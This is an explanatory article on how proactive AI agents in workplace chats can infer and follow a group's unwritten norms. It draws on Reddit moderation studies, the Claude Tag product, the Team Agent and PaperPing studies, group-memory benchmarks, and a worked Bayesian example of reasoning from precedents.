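# How AI agents that speak unprompted in a group can learn and follow its norms

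## Local norms and agents that speak unprompted

A proactive agent is an AI system that can send a message or act without anyone asking it to at that moment. Several companies now sell such agents for workplace chats, where they read colleagues' messages and sometimes join in. Whether a group welcomes an agent's message depends both on whether the message is true and useful and on expectations that vary between groups and that members have seldom written down.

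Suppose Marta writes in her team's channel that the quarterly client report has gone out. The team's AI agent checks the report against the team's spreadsheet and finds a wrong total. Within a minute, it replies under her message with the right figure and offers to prepare a corrected copy. The correction is accurate, important and polite, but it breaks a custom of this team. People here tell the author about a mistake privately, and the author then announces the correction. Nobody decided on this custom or wrote it down. The team next door would have welcomed the same reply, because people there post errors in the channel at once so that nobody keeps using a wrong number.

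### Norms, and how the two kinds come apart

The custom in Marta's team is a norm. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) defines social norms as rules and standards that a group's members understand, and that guide or constrain behaviour without the force of law. Any penalty for breaking a norm comes from fellow members. A local norm is one that holds in one group but may not hold in another.

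A descriptive norm is what members of a group usually do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. In Marta's team the two coincide, since people usually correct each other in private and would disapprove of a public correction. But the two often differ. A team may answer messages at eleven every night while most of its members wish the habit would stop, which makes it a descriptive norm without approval. The same team may agree that whoever runs a meeting should post a summary, though hardly anyone does. Members may also neither approve nor disapprove of a regular pattern. For example, nobody may post on Wednesday mornings simply because there is a standing meeting then.

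The gap matters a great deal for an agent that learns by watching, because message logs show what people do much more clearly than what they approve of. An agent that learned from the late-night team's logs would start sending reminders at eleven at night.

### Which norms are shared and which are local

Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured how widely communities on Reddit share norms. Reddit has more than a million forums, called subreddits, each moderated by some of its own members. The researchers collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 top subreddits removed between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran the comments through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each subreddit would have removed comments posted elsewhere. Finally, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers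 tended to agree and identified by hand the norms broken by the comments each group would remove.

Some norms held across most of Reddit. Moderators nearly everywhere removed personal attacks, misogyny, racist or homophobic abuse, and criticism of moderators. Other norms held only in certain groups of subreddits, such as a norm against comments that only say thank you or acknowledge a good point, which would be ordinary courtesy in most settings. Some norms were specific to a single subreddit. For example, moderators of r/AskScience, where people put questions to scientists, removed comments that explained new discoveries with high-school science.

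Removals show what moderators disapproved of, but moderators are a small part of any community, and removals don't show what members were glad to read. The comparison between communities also relies on a classifier's guesses about how moderators would have treated comments they never saw. Still, the layering of norms is hard to explain by these limitations alone. It predicts that a newcomer who brings only general good manners to a subreddit will avoid insults but may well break a local norm by posting a thank-you.

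Reading the posted rules would teach an agent only some of a group's norms. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, studied 100,000 subreddits and found the same mixture in written rules, which depended on the individual subreddit but also shared features across the site. But about half of all subreddits had no explicit rules, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues report that most of the norms they identified from removals were not in the written rules.

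In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that what counts as appropriate depends on the group, a person's role in it and the occasion. People act differently with friends, with family and at the office, and a comedy-writing assistant should not behave like a customer-service representative. On their account, people repeat a pattern of behaviour because of precedent, and the pattern becomes a norm when members regularly show approval of it or disapproval of departures from it. Explicit norms can be stated as rules, while implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are hard to put into any standard wording, although everyone recognises a breach.

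Two parts of the theory apply directly to agents in teams. The first is that a norm's content is often arbitrary. Marta's team corrects people privately and the team next door does it publicly, and both practices are equally defensible. An agent therefore needs evidence from the group to learn which norm applies, because it can't work that out by reasoning about what would be most helpful.

The second concerns group size. Leibo and colleagues argue that norms govern conduct among strangers, and that no individual can change them alone. Among family and friends, they argue, what is appropriate depends on the history of those particular people, as when friends take turns paying for dinner. They use the word "norm" only for the larger setting. A team of eight falls between the two, and an agent that joins it has to get both kinds of expectation right, so "local norm" here covers both. Leibo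 and colleagues offer this as a theory, and hold that a theory can only be judged by its usefulness. It gives reasons to expect that general manners will fall short in a team, but finding out how far short requires observation.

### What changes when nobody has asked

When a colleague asks an assistant for last month's sales figures, the request shows what the colleague wants, when they want it, and where the answer should go. It also gives the assistant permission to speak. An agent that speaks unprompted must guess all of this from the surrounding conversation.

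*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2025) gives the main argument against having agents wait until someone asks, which is that people cannot ask about a gap they do not know exists. Marta, for example, did not know that her total was wrong. The paper also warns that unprompted help can misdirect attention, overwhelm people or do harm, and it describes the limits using a framework from research on employee initiative. In this framework, every job has a core of fixed duties, where improvising is dangerous. Around the core is an area of discretion, where initiative is welcome because others can still correct mistakes. Initiative beyond that area is overreach and leads to conflict even when it is well meant. The framework assumes that employees can tell where their discretion ends from shared norms, feedback and signals from the institution, but an agent new to the team lacks that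 ability.

An agent that speaks in a group also takes time from everyone who reads its message, whereas a poor answer to one person wastes only that person's time. In a channel of forty people, a message that takes fifteen seconds to read uses ten minutes of the group's time, even if only one member finds it useful and the other thirty-nine never asked for anything.

An assistant that receives a question has to reply, even if only to refuse, but a proactive agent can stay silent after any message. In most conversations, most messages need no response from it. The agent can err by interrupting when it should not or by failing to give a useful warning. Members easily notice the first kind of error but rarely the second, so their complaints are a much better guide to unwanted interruptions than to missed warnings.

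### Context, memory and retrieval

A large language model writes the agent's messages. It is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text it receives is its context, which consists of the recent messages, instructions from whoever set up the agent, and anything else the surrounding software adds. Only the context and what the model learned in training can affect its reply. Training gives the model a good deal of general sense. For example, Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned that a stray sweet wrapper is less likely to belong to someone than a stray phone. But training does not teach the model the habits of a particular team.

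Stored memory is a set of notes that the agent's software keeps between sessions and adds to the model's context when they seem relevant. The model itself does not change. An agent "remembers" that a team likes its reports as tables because the software adds a note saying so each time.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of material, such as documents or old messages, and adds the passages it finds to the context before the model writes. Memory holds what a person or the agent chose to note down, while retrieval goes back to the original material but may find the wrong passage. Products often combine the two. In its account of the data its Slack agent keeps, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, separately lists the messages the agent was shown, the material it retrieved while working, and the notes it saved.

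The agent would have to learn the custom in Marta's team by one of these routes. But team members point out each other's mistakes by private message, so the channel contains only members' announcements of corrections to their own work. The agent can read, retrieve or make notes on those announcements, but they may not show that a colleague found the mistake first and raised it privately.

### Agents now in use

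That Slack agent is Claude Tag. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), published on 23 June, presents it as a team member in Slack, a workplace chat service that divides conversation into channels. Everyone in a channel shares one Claude, and administrators decide which channels it may join and which tools and data it may use in each. At launch it had an optional "ambient" mode, in which it passed on information it judged people might need and followed up on threads and tasks that people had forgotten. Fortune (2026) also reported the follow-ups.

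Claude Tag first used a small classifier to decide whether to speak, judging each new message on its own. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), dated 13 August, gives an example of what this missed: one engineer posts a theory about a bug, another posts the evidence for it, and neither message alone asks for anything. Anthropic replaced the classifier with the main model, which reads across the whole channel before choosing whether to reply, start longer work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or say nothing. Anthropic says this improved the agent's judgment of when to respond by roughly 30 per cent. It published no test set or baseline, so the figure at best shows the direction of the change.

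Under the current default, which Anthropic calls "Respond automatically", Claude reads the messages in its channels even when nobody has tagged it (typed its name with an @ sign), and usually does nothing. It may answer briefly if it already has the answer, or offer to take on a next step. It starts longer work on an untagged message only if someone in the channel has told it to take on that kind of work, which is more cautious than the example in the August announcement. It also records whether people act on its unprompted replies, and replies less where they ignore them. It stops reading a channel after more than ten days in which nobody tags it and it posts nothing, unless the channel is attached to on-call work. Members can set a channel so that Claude replies only when tagged, unless an administrator has locked the setting.

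Claude's memory is also separated by channel, with one exception. Each channel has its own notes, which anyone in the channel can read and correct. Anthropic also gives Claude a set of workspace notes, meant for conventions that hold across the organisation. Claude can add to these from any public channel and reads them in every channel, including private ones. Whether a custom stays local therefore depends on which set of notes Claude records it in.

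Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* explains why one setting would not suit every channel. People in a busy feedback channel may want the agent to answer everything, because they correct its wrong answers, while questions it misses go unanswered. People in a planning channel may want it to post only a scheduled update.

Rival products rely on people to state more of the norm themselves. Adapt, which also sells an agent for Slack, has it reply only to mentions by default. Users can switch a channel or a single thread to a "smart mode" and describe in plain language what the agent should respond to, such as bug reports. The company says an agent with low sensitivity is no better than one that waits for mentions, but high sensitivity risks spamming the channel. Dust's *Slack Auto-Reply without @mention* describes a simpler setup for support and question-and-answer channels, where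 an agent can reply to every message. That is reasonable where the norm is plain and everyone who posts wants an answer. Larger companies are also in the market. Salesforce, which owns Slack, announced thirty new AI features for Slack and its own assistant, Slackbot, in early April, according to Techzine's *Anthropic Claude Tag is an AI colleague for Slack*.

All of these describe how a product should behave, and nearly all come from the companies that sell it. They don't show how a team responds to having such an agent in the group.

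### The Team Agent study

The fullest account of that is a Google paper, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), which describes Team Agent, a proactive agent that a large technology company placed in its own staff's chats, documents and bug trackers. The agent had its own account, as a colleague would, and a separate memory for each team. People could tag it, and it could also act unprompted, for example by filing a bug after reading a discussion, scheduling a meeting, or suggesting that two people take a long exchange elsewhere. Over five months it worked with more than 20 teams, in conversations that totalled over 41,000 turns by people and the agent. More than 11,000 of those turns were the agent's, counting both answers to requests and unprompted messages.

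The findings come from interviews the researchers held in June and July 2026 with 17 people from 11 of the teams, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers, and their time with the agent ranged from one week to five months. The researchers used a short survey to choose people from different jobs and teams, with both favourable and unfavourable attitudes. The interviewers did not help build Team Agent and did not share the raw interviews with its developers, but some of those developers are co-authors of the paper, and both groups worked for the same company.

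A study of this design is good at finding kinds of breakdown. Participants described real incidents in teams with a long shared history, whereas earlier research had mostly put strangers together for a short laboratory task. The incidents included outdated documents cited as current and jokes taken literally. When several people in different teams independently describe the same kind of problem, designers have good reason to plan for it.

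The study cannot show how often such trouble occurs. The researchers picked participants for the variety of their views, so the share of unhappy people among the 17 is weak evidence of the share among all users. They also asked participants to recall a specific occasion when the agent had helped and one when it had done harm, so someone who had one bad experience in five months could report it as readily as someone who had one every day. They did not compare these teams with similar teams that had no agent or a quieter one. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and on a single company whose staff were already keen to experiment with AI. They suggest that later studies use the conversation logs, which would be needed to count unwelcome messages.

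## Building a record of the group from its messages and documents

An agent that joins an established team often finds years of messages in the team's channels. These show what members shared, who replied to whom and which posts got a thumbs-up. Someone has to decide how much of this to store, in what form, and how the agent will find the relevant parts when it considers speaking.

*Social-RAG* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to build such a record and reports a trial in working research groups. Its agent, PaperPing, posts unprompted recommendations of academic papers in the groups' Slack channels. Social-RAG uses retrieval-augmented generation, which normally looks up facts to make a model's answer correct, to look up social signals instead. These are traces of what members care about or approve of, such as a reply, a reaction or a mention. The aim is a message that also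 suits its readers.

The software first collects past interactions and builds an index of the things the agent might talk about and how members responded to them. When the agent has something to suggest, the software retrieves the signals that connect the suggestion to this group, ranks them, and passes the strongest to a language model, which writes a short message. The agent posts the message in the shared channel, and the software adds members' reactions to the index, where they influence later suggestions.

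### Why PaperPing does not simply read the chat

A simpler design would paste pieces of the conversation into the model's context and have the model infer what the group likes. Wang and colleagues found that this performed poorly. Their finding is plausible, but they give no measurements, so it reflects their experience as designers rather than an experimental result.

PaperPing treats each paper as an item and attaches to it every message, comment and reaction about it. Without these links, a search for messages about a paper's subject would miss a reply like "really like this paper!", which doesn't mention the subject, and a thumbs-up, which contains no text. Some facts also emerge only from a count across many messages, such as that members have liked several papers by the same author.

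The drawback is that designers must decide in advance what counts as an item. PaperPing reads members' interactions only on messages that share a paper, a limit the researchers chose to protect privacy. If someone complains that the channel has become too noisy on Fridays, and the message doesn't link to a paper, PaperPing doesn't record it.

### One recommendation from start to finish

The appendix to *Social-RAG* traces how the paper *EvalLM* is recommended to a channel. The researchers made up the channel's details to avoid exposing real members. *EvalLM* describes a tool for testing and revising prompts, the instructions people give a language model. Someone in the channel has already shared *Herding AI Cats*, a paper on designing a chatbot through prompts, and one member has liked *Safer-Instruct*, a paper on automatically producing training data for safer models.

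PaperPing scans the channel's messages for links to papers. For each paper, it stores an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the paper's content so that papers on similar subjects get similar numbers. It also stores the messages that mention the paper, who posted them and when, the emoji reactions, and the thread comments. It fetches the paper's authors, their institutions, its citations, and its journal or conference from Semantic Scholar, a public database of research. Members can also link their own publication records.

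When a recommendation is due, PaperPing takes recent papers that received a positive emoji or at least one comment and sends them to Semantic Scholar's recommendation service. The service returns similar new papers, in this case EvalLM. So an ordinary recommender chooses the paper based on the group's reactions, and the language model only explains the choice.

PaperPing then runs nine checks for social signals, which fall into three groups:

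- Details of the new paper that mean something to this channel. One of EvalLM's authors is a member, so the message should congratulate him. PaperPing also checks whether the paper's other authors or its conference have come up in the channel in the past three months.
- Connections to papers that members have already shared. EvalLM cites *Herding AI Cats*. Shared authors or similar embeddings would also count, and PaperPing retrieves what members said about the earlier paper.
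- Connections to particular members. EvalLM's embedding is close to that of *Safer-Instruct*, so the person who liked *Safer-Instruct* may want to see it.

A busy channel can produce many such signals. PaperPing keeps only a few, using rules that the researchers refined over several months of trials.

The language model, a version of GPT-4, then writes the explanation in stages. In separate prompts, PaperPing instructs it to summarize EvalLM in under 350 characters, to explain how EvalLM relates to *Herding AI Cats* using the passages in which EvalLM cites it, and to explain how EvalLM relates to *Safer-Instruct*, or answer "NONE" if the two papers are unrelated. In the final stage, the model merges the answers into one short message, with instructions to keep every name, number and expression of uncertainty and to bold at most three phrases. If a kind of signal is missing, PaperPing skips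 the matching stage.

Wang and colleagues say that this approach reduces hallucinations, or statements a model makes up, but they report no test of this. Their own example shows that errors can still occur. The final message, as printed, says that EvalLM may interest the member because they liked EvalLM, describes it in words that belong to *Safer-Instruct*, and omits the connection to *Herding AI Cats*. The retrieved facts were correct, but the sentence combining them was not. The mix-up may have come from the model or from the editing that removed names. The prompt about earlier papers also instructs the model to assume that members' thoughts about them are not negative, so a critical comment could be treated as a sign of interest.

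PaperPing posts the explanation in the channel and lists the paper's title, authors and conference below it. It tags the interested member unless it has tagged them very recently. If the explanation refers to a paper that someone shared earlier, it links to that thread so anyone can check what the claim is based on. One participant said that correct links to who had suggested or reacted to a paper helped them trust the recommendation. If members give EvalLM a thumbs-up or comment on it, PaperPing adds it to the papers it uses to find the next one.

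### What PaperPing learned, and what people set

Before deploying PaperPing, Wang and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who regularly discussed papers in group chats. Interviewees said they tried to connect the papers they shared to the group by quoting a passage, explaining why the paper mattered or tagging a colleague. They looked at what others had shared, and how people had responded, to judge what to post and how often, in effect inferring the group's norms from the channel's history. Some found this a lot of work, and one called it "free labor". Some junior researchers worried about taking up space with papers their seniors might think weak.

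The researchers also surveyed 26 people from two Slack channels about how a recommendation should look. A neutral tone appealed to 92.3 per cent and simple formatting to 96.2 per cent, while only 15.4 per cent supported promotional language and 7.7 per cent humour. Sixty per cent of undergraduates were receptive to emojis, compared with 43 per cent of people at PhD level.

These answers and feedback from the trials shaped the messages that PaperPing sent to every channel. PaperPing learned which topics a channel discussed and which members cared about them, but not how its members liked people to speak. The designers set the tone, length and format in the prompts. They also decided which emojis counted as approval, although in some channels a thumbs-up only meant that someone had seen the message. Members chose whether recommendations came daily, every other day or weekly. Wang and colleagues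 suggest that future work could adapt the agent's tone, level of detail and posting frequency to each group.

The PaperPing study describes a range of ways to fit an agent to its setting. The least tailored agent behaves the same everywhere. A more tailored one follows rules for a type of group. Project teams in the study, for example, wanted every closely related paper, while reading groups wanted variety. The most tailored agents adapt to one particular group or to individual members. PaperPing fitted its choice of papers to the group and its explanations to both the group and individuals, but its manner hardly changed between channels.

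So PaperPing mostly learned interests, which are different from norms about conduct. In Marta's team, the same design could learn that four colleagues care a lot about the quarterly client report. It might then tag all four under her message when it corrected her total, which would make the breach of custom worse. To learn that colleagues raise mistakes privately, the software would need to index other items, such as past mistakes, and record who pointed each one out, where, and how the author responded. The workflow would allow this, but PaperPing did not try it.

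### How useful members found it

Wang and colleagues ran PaperPing for three months in 18 Slack channels that together reached more than 500 people. The channels belonged to labs, project teams, reading groups and seminars, and ranged from two members to over 200. PaperPing made 832 recommendations. The researchers recruited 28 members to evaluate it, including some who had barely used it, and asked each to rate five recommendations from their own channel.

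Raters judged 75.7 per cent of the 136 recommendations in this sample relevant to the group and 59.6 per cent relevant to themselves. The 28 raters rated five papers each, so nearly every recommendation had only one rater, and the higher figure mostly reflects individual members' guesses about what their colleagues would find relevant. The gap still matters in a shared channel, because a message can be relevant to the group but irrelevant to many of the people who have to scroll past it.

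Three quarters of participants agreed that PaperPing's explanations were sufficient, while 29 per cent said the same of the explanations colleagues gave when they shared papers. But participants trusted their colleagues more. One said they would read a paper without thinking twice if someone familiar with the project suggested it, but would first judge whether a paper from PaperPing was worth their time.

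Eleven channels were still voluntarily using PaperPing more than six months after the study ended. Another stopped using it after a week. Judging by the study's records, this was probably a lab channel whose members had shared 233 papers before PaperPing arrived, compared with 31 in the next busiest channel. A group with that much history gives an agent plenty to learn from but may have little need for its recommendations. One channel is too few to show that this is why its members stopped using PaperPing.

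The participants, who volunteered and so were open to such an agent, found most of PaperPing's suggestions relevant. No channel received recommendations that ignored its history for comparison, so the ratings don't show how much of that relevance came from the group's own record. PaperPing worked less well where signals were old, sparse or came from a few active members, and its effect on how much people posted varied between channels.

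### Whether the model's wording helped

Wang and colleagues did run a controlled comparison of the explanations. For each paper, participants saw four versions in random order:

- a short summary of the paper, with nothing about the group
- the social signals alone, set out in a fixed template
- the template and the summary together
- PaperPing's usual message, in which the language model combined the signals and the summary

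Participants rated both versions that combined signals with a summary significantly better than the summary alone at showing why a paper was relevant to the group. The template alone did worst on nearly every question, evidently because people wanted to know what a paper was about before they cared who might like it.

The model-written message did not significantly beat the template plus summary on any question, though with 28 participants the study could have missed a small difference. Some participants valued the model's version because it pointed out connections they had not considered. Others found its connections vague or speculative, and one preferred the template because it "felt a little bit more objective". The practical lesson for builders is to get the retrieved evidence right first. A template that gives the exact reaction and a link to the thread costs less to run than a chain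 of prompts, and it can't mix up two papers the way the EvalLM message did.

### Other ways to store a group's history

An agent could read the whole transcript each time, keep running summaries in its memory, search the original messages, or rely on guidelines that people write for it. These options differ in how much they cost to run, how easily members can trace a claim to its source, and what they miss.

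| Method | Cost | Traceability | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript in context | Very high for each decision | Good, if the agent cites the message | Scattered evidence, when the model is weak |
| Running memory summaries | Moderate to build, low to read | Poor, unless notes link to messages | Who said what, disagreement, changed decisions |
| Search over original messages | Very low to build, low to read | Good | Messages that matter but do not resemble the current one |
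| Extracted items and signals, as in Social-RAG | Design work for each kind of item | Good, through links to threads | Anything the designers did not define as an item |
| Written guidelines | Staff time, and very little to read | Good, if they carry a name and a date | Unwritten customs and recent changes |

Two 2026 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, allow a closer comparison of several of these. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, simulated a year of group chats in five projects at an invented company with 170 employees, and wrote 2,400 questions about them. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, simulated about 120,000 messages across four industries. Language models wrote the chats in both. The benchmarks test whether a system can find and apply what a group said, which an agent must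 be able to do before it can follow a norm. They do not test whether real colleagues would welcome the agent's messages.

#### Reading the whole transcript

Hu and colleagues gave three models a project's entire history, roughly a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They compared this with four memory products that gave the same models only 1,000 to 3,000 tokens per question. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 72.6 per cent of questions correctly with the full history and between 52 and 59 per cent with the memory products. The two weaker models did slightly better with the best memory product than with the full history.

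Some of the questions concerned unstated norms. In one, someone has to add a field to a data format that several teams share, and the question is who should own the change. One developer defined the format and wrote about ten relevant messages, while another only uses it but wrote more than thirty. The right answer is the developer who defined it, so a system that went by the number of messages would choose the wrong person. On these questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97 per cent with the full history and 80 to 86 per cent with the memory products. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the weaker models, scored 63 per cent with the full history but 97 per cent when the researchers showed it just the relevant passages, so its difficulty was in finding the evidence among a million tokens rather than in applying the norm.

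The full history also helped with communication style, which matters to an agent that has to sound right in a group. Gemini 3 Flash matched a person's style in 67 per cent of cases with the full history, but in fewer than 39 per cent with any of the memory products. Style is a pattern across hundreds of messages, and a few retrieved snippets rarely capture it. *RippleMem* (2026) links memories of related events in a graph. It beat both the full history and five other memory systems on seven of the benchmark's nine kinds of question, but even it did not lead on style or members' skills.

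Cost is the main obstacle to reading everything, especially for an agent that considers speaking after every message. The simulated projects averaged 28 messages a day. By the end of the year, an agent that reread the whole history each time would process over 20 million tokens a day for one project, while one that read 3,000 tokens each time would process 84,000. Software can reuse some of the work from one message to the next, so the difference in price would be smaller than that but still large.

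#### Keeping running summaries

Many memory systems extract facts from messages as they arrive and store them as short notes. Yang and colleagues tested five such systems against BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks messages by the words they share with a question and gives rare words more weight. The best memory system answered 46.0 per cent of questions correctly. BM25 answered 43.2 per cent correctly, more than the other four systems, although building its index took almost no resources.

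Building the memories and one other graph-based index in the test cost between $0.31 and $51.04 per industry. Each industry had about 30,000 messages on average, so even the most expensive system cost a fraction of a cent per message. The main objection is the poor results, which Yang and colleagues attribute to what the systems discarded, such as thread structure and speakers' identities. They found that one system, Mem0, answered under 5 per cent of questions about changed decisions because it stored new statements beside old ones without reconciling them. *EGCForest* (2026), a study of memory for company group chats, adds that compressed memories can merge conflicting claims and make the original messages harder to reach.

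These losses are serious for an agent trying to learn a norm. Suppose the note "the team prefers private corrections" replaces the messages it was based on. Nobody can then tell whether the team lead or a newcomer said this, whether it was a joke, or whether three people disagreed. An injunctive norm depends on who approves and how many of them do, so a summary that leaves out the speakers loses much of the evidence. Notes that members can read and correct, like those in Claude Tag, reduce the problem, but a member who did not see the original discussion may not know that a note is wrong.

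The benchmark may somewhat understate what these memory systems can do. GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old model, extracted the facts, and a stronger model might have kept more of them. Yang and colleagues also rejected any question that a competent retrieval system could answer, so the scores are low partly because the questions were chosen to be hard. That rule should have lowered the scores of keyword search at least as much as those of the memory systems, which makes the strong results of keyword search harder to dismiss.

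#### Searching the original messages

Later work keeps the original messages and focuses on finding and arranging them. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers a question by first running a keyword search that returns 36 messages. If several of these are on the same topic and close together in time, the system treats them as part of one discussion and searches the messages around them. A language model keeps the messages that help answer the question. The system then links these and marks whether each later message replaces an earlier one or only explains it.

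With GPT-5.5 writing the answers, this system scored 63.1 per cent in its developers' own tests on the questions from Yang and colleagues, against 54.5 per cent for the best rival. Keyword search that also used details such as each message's author and channel scored 49.3 per cent. The developers also report that the system scored 79.5 per cent on the questions from Hu and colleagues while reading at most 8,192 tokens of evidence per question.

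A separate test by Guo and colleagues shows why the links matter. When they gave a model a plain list of messages in date order, accuracy peaked at 36 messages and then fell as they added more. Linking the same messages raised accuracy at every length, and by 7.6 percentage points at 48 messages. A longer list contains more abandoned proposals, which the model can't easily tell from the final decision. The full system still correctly answered only 39 per cent of questions about changed decisions, so an agent could easily follow a custom that the group has dropped.

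For an agent learning norms, the evidence favours keeping the original messages, with their authors, times and threads, and using summaries mainly to find them. But search results depend on what the agent looks for, and a proactive agent has to think of its own question, whereas the benchmarks supply one. If Marta's agent searches for messages that resemble "the quarterly client report has gone out", it will find old reports. To learn how the team handles errors, it must search for past mistakes, which may have involved quite different documents and people.

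#### Relying on written guidelines

An agent with guidelines or a handbook does not need to search. A page of instructions fits into its context every time, is quick to read, and can include the author's name and a date. The author can also state explicitly what members approve of. If someone in Marta's team had written "tell the author privately", the agent would not have needed to infer anything.

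But someone has to write the guideline first. Many groups never do, and members may not be aware of a custom they follow. A guideline also records what its author approved of when they wrote it, which may differ from what the group wants now.

Hu and colleagues tested this with questions in which an old handbook names one software tool and a later policy replaces it with another. Gemini 3 Flash answered all the questions about changed rules correctly when it had the full history, and 78 to 91 per cent of them correctly when it used the memory products. An agent with only the handbook would have given the old answer. An agent that relies on guidelines therefore also needs later messages, and the dates of both, to tell when a newer decision has replaced the written rule.

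## Inferring an unstated norm from precedents

Most groups have no written guideline on how to correct a colleague or respond to bad news, so an agent has to work out what members expect. This norm inference starts from precedents, which are earlier exchanges in the group that show how members handled a similar situation.

One sample chat in *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), a test of whether language models pick up a group's unstated norms, takes place among students on a master's course in macroeconomics just after exam results come out. Toby writes that he failed, and Farah asks whether he went wrong in the dynamic programming section or the essay. Later Farah reports a bad mark of her own, and Elena asks whether she used the wrong discount factor. Then Elena discovers that her own mark is 45, not 72. In most groups the next person would say they were sorry to hear it, but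 both earlier replies to bad news in this chat asked what went wrong and offered no comfort.

### From earlier exchanges to a rule

The agent first has to find comparable situations, which may not share a topic with the current one. For Elena's news, a message about a failed job interview would be a better precedent than one about the exam timetable. If the agent misjudges what kind of situation it is in, the precedents it finds will not help. A participant in the Team Agent study told Qadri and colleagues that the agent interrupted lively discussions to suggest that two people meet to resolve their differences, when they were only adding points of view. Knowing how the team resolves conflicts would not have helped the agent, because there was no conflict.

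The agent then looks at what members did in each comparable situation. It has to look for exceptions as hard as it looks for examples. If it searches only for practical replies, for instance, it will miss an afternoon when four people sent hugs instead.

The agent can then look at how the others responded. Toby might have answered Farah's question and thanked her, or a third student might have told her to give him a minute. In Leibo and colleagues' account, a pattern becomes a norm through regular approval or disapproval, so these responses matter at least as much as the replies themselves.

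Finally, the agent has to decide whether the pattern is a coincidence, a habit that nobody would defend, or a norm. Even a norm may apply only to some members, and the agent may not be one of them.

### How much three precedents should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence, shows how much a few precedents should change the agent's estimate. The numbers in this example are invented.

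Suppose that, before reading any messages, the agent gives a 5 per cent chance that the group answers bad news with practical help only. If the group has this norm, 95 per cent of replies to bad news will be purely practical, since people sometimes slip. If it does not, 30 per cent will be purely practical anyway, because some people respond to trouble that way. A practical reply is therefore about 3.17 times as likely with the norm as without it (0.95 divided by 0.3), and each one multiplies the odds on the norm by 3.17. The odds start at 1 to 19. After three practical replies, they are about 1.67 to 1, which is a probability of 63 per cent:

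0.05 × 0.95³ ÷ (0.05 × 0.95³ + 0.95 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.63

One precedent would have raised the probability to 14 per cent and two to 35 per cent. A fourth would raise it to 84 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on how common practical replies are in groups without the norm. If the members are engineers who would reply practically 60 per cent of the time even without the norm, the same three precedents raise the probability only to 17 per cent. An agent therefore needs an estimate of how similar groups behave before it can tell whether a pattern is unusual. A language model can estimate this roughly from its training.

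One exception can outweigh several examples. With the original numbers, a sympathetic reply is 14 times as likely without the norm as with it, so one such reply would lower the probability of the norm from 63 to 11 per cent. The calculation also treats the three replies as independent evidence. If two people merely echoed the first reply in the same thread, the three together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

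As with the team that answers messages at eleven at night, an agent can't tell from a log of practical replies whether members would mind someone offering comfort. It can learn that only from how they react when someone does, which may never happen in a group where everyone follows the norm.

The agent does not always have to decide whether a group has the norm before it acts. On these numbers, a practical question is an ordinary reply in a group without the norm and the expected one in a group with it, so asking one is reasonable even at 35 per cent. In Marta's team, a private message about the wrong total would be similarly reasonable. In the team next door, it would leave colleagues using the wrong number for a little longer, which is a real harm but may be smaller than that of embarrassing Marta.

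### Why disapproval is hard to read

A sanction is a reaction meant to make someone comply with a norm, and seeing one is much better evidence of a norm than seeing people comply. In the invented example, suppose the agent has seen three practical replies and one sympathetic one, and puts the probability of the norm at 11 per cent. Another member then tells the sympathiser that people don't do that here. If such a rebuke is 20 times as likely with the norm as without it, the probability rises to about 70 per cent. If instead nobody responds to the sympathetic message, and silence is 1.4 times as likely with the norm, the probability rises only to 14 per cent. Most messages in a busy chat get no reply, so silence is weak evidence that any one of them broke a norm.

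Unfortunately for an agent, people seem to prefer quiet sanctions. Rashidi, Kapadia and colleagues (2020), in *It's easier than causing confrontation*, interviewed 23 college students about what they did when someone posted something inappropriate on social media. Twenty had complained to other people out of the offender's sight, thirteen had ignored it on purpose, and five had withheld a like or a reply to show that they disapproved. Most of the strategies the students described were either invisible to the offender or visible but unexplained.

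When the students did speak up, they often disguised the criticism, especially with people close to them. One left a sharp comment on her mother's selfies. When her mother's friends objected, she wrote that she was joking, but she told the interviewer she was partly serious. Another student replied in support of a cousin's political post and deliberately ignored an uncle's hostile comment beneath it. Only someone who knew the family would have recognised the reply as a rebuke to the uncle. Students who confronted a friend directly mostly did so in person or by private message, much as Marta's colleagues do.

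An agent that reads only one channel would miss the complaints and the private messages. It could count a post's likes, but it could not tell whether someone deliberately withheld a like or was just too busy to give one. Rashidi and colleagues also point out that offenders may take a lack of reaction as support, and an agent could make the same mistake about its own messages.

The students were talking about friends, relatives and acquaintances on sites such as Facebook and Snapchat, and many of their complaints concerned privacy. Colleagues may behave differently, although people who have to keep working together share the students' main reason for being indirect, which was to avoid damaging a relationship. Winiarek and colleagues observe that groups sanction members through downvotes, oblique replies and selective silence rather than explicit correction. They cite the interviews with students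 and similar evidence from a study of identity-based online communities by Beadle, Warner and Vasek (2025).

People may be less tactful with software because they have less of a relationship to protect. One participant in the Team Agent study recalled an engineering lead telling the agent to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel. An agent can easily notice that sanction, but can't tell from it whether it talked too much, on the wrong subject or in the wrong place. Another participant observed that people take the time to explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful already. If both reactions are common, agents will get blunter feedback and fewer explanations than new employees do, but two remarks from one company are thin evidence.

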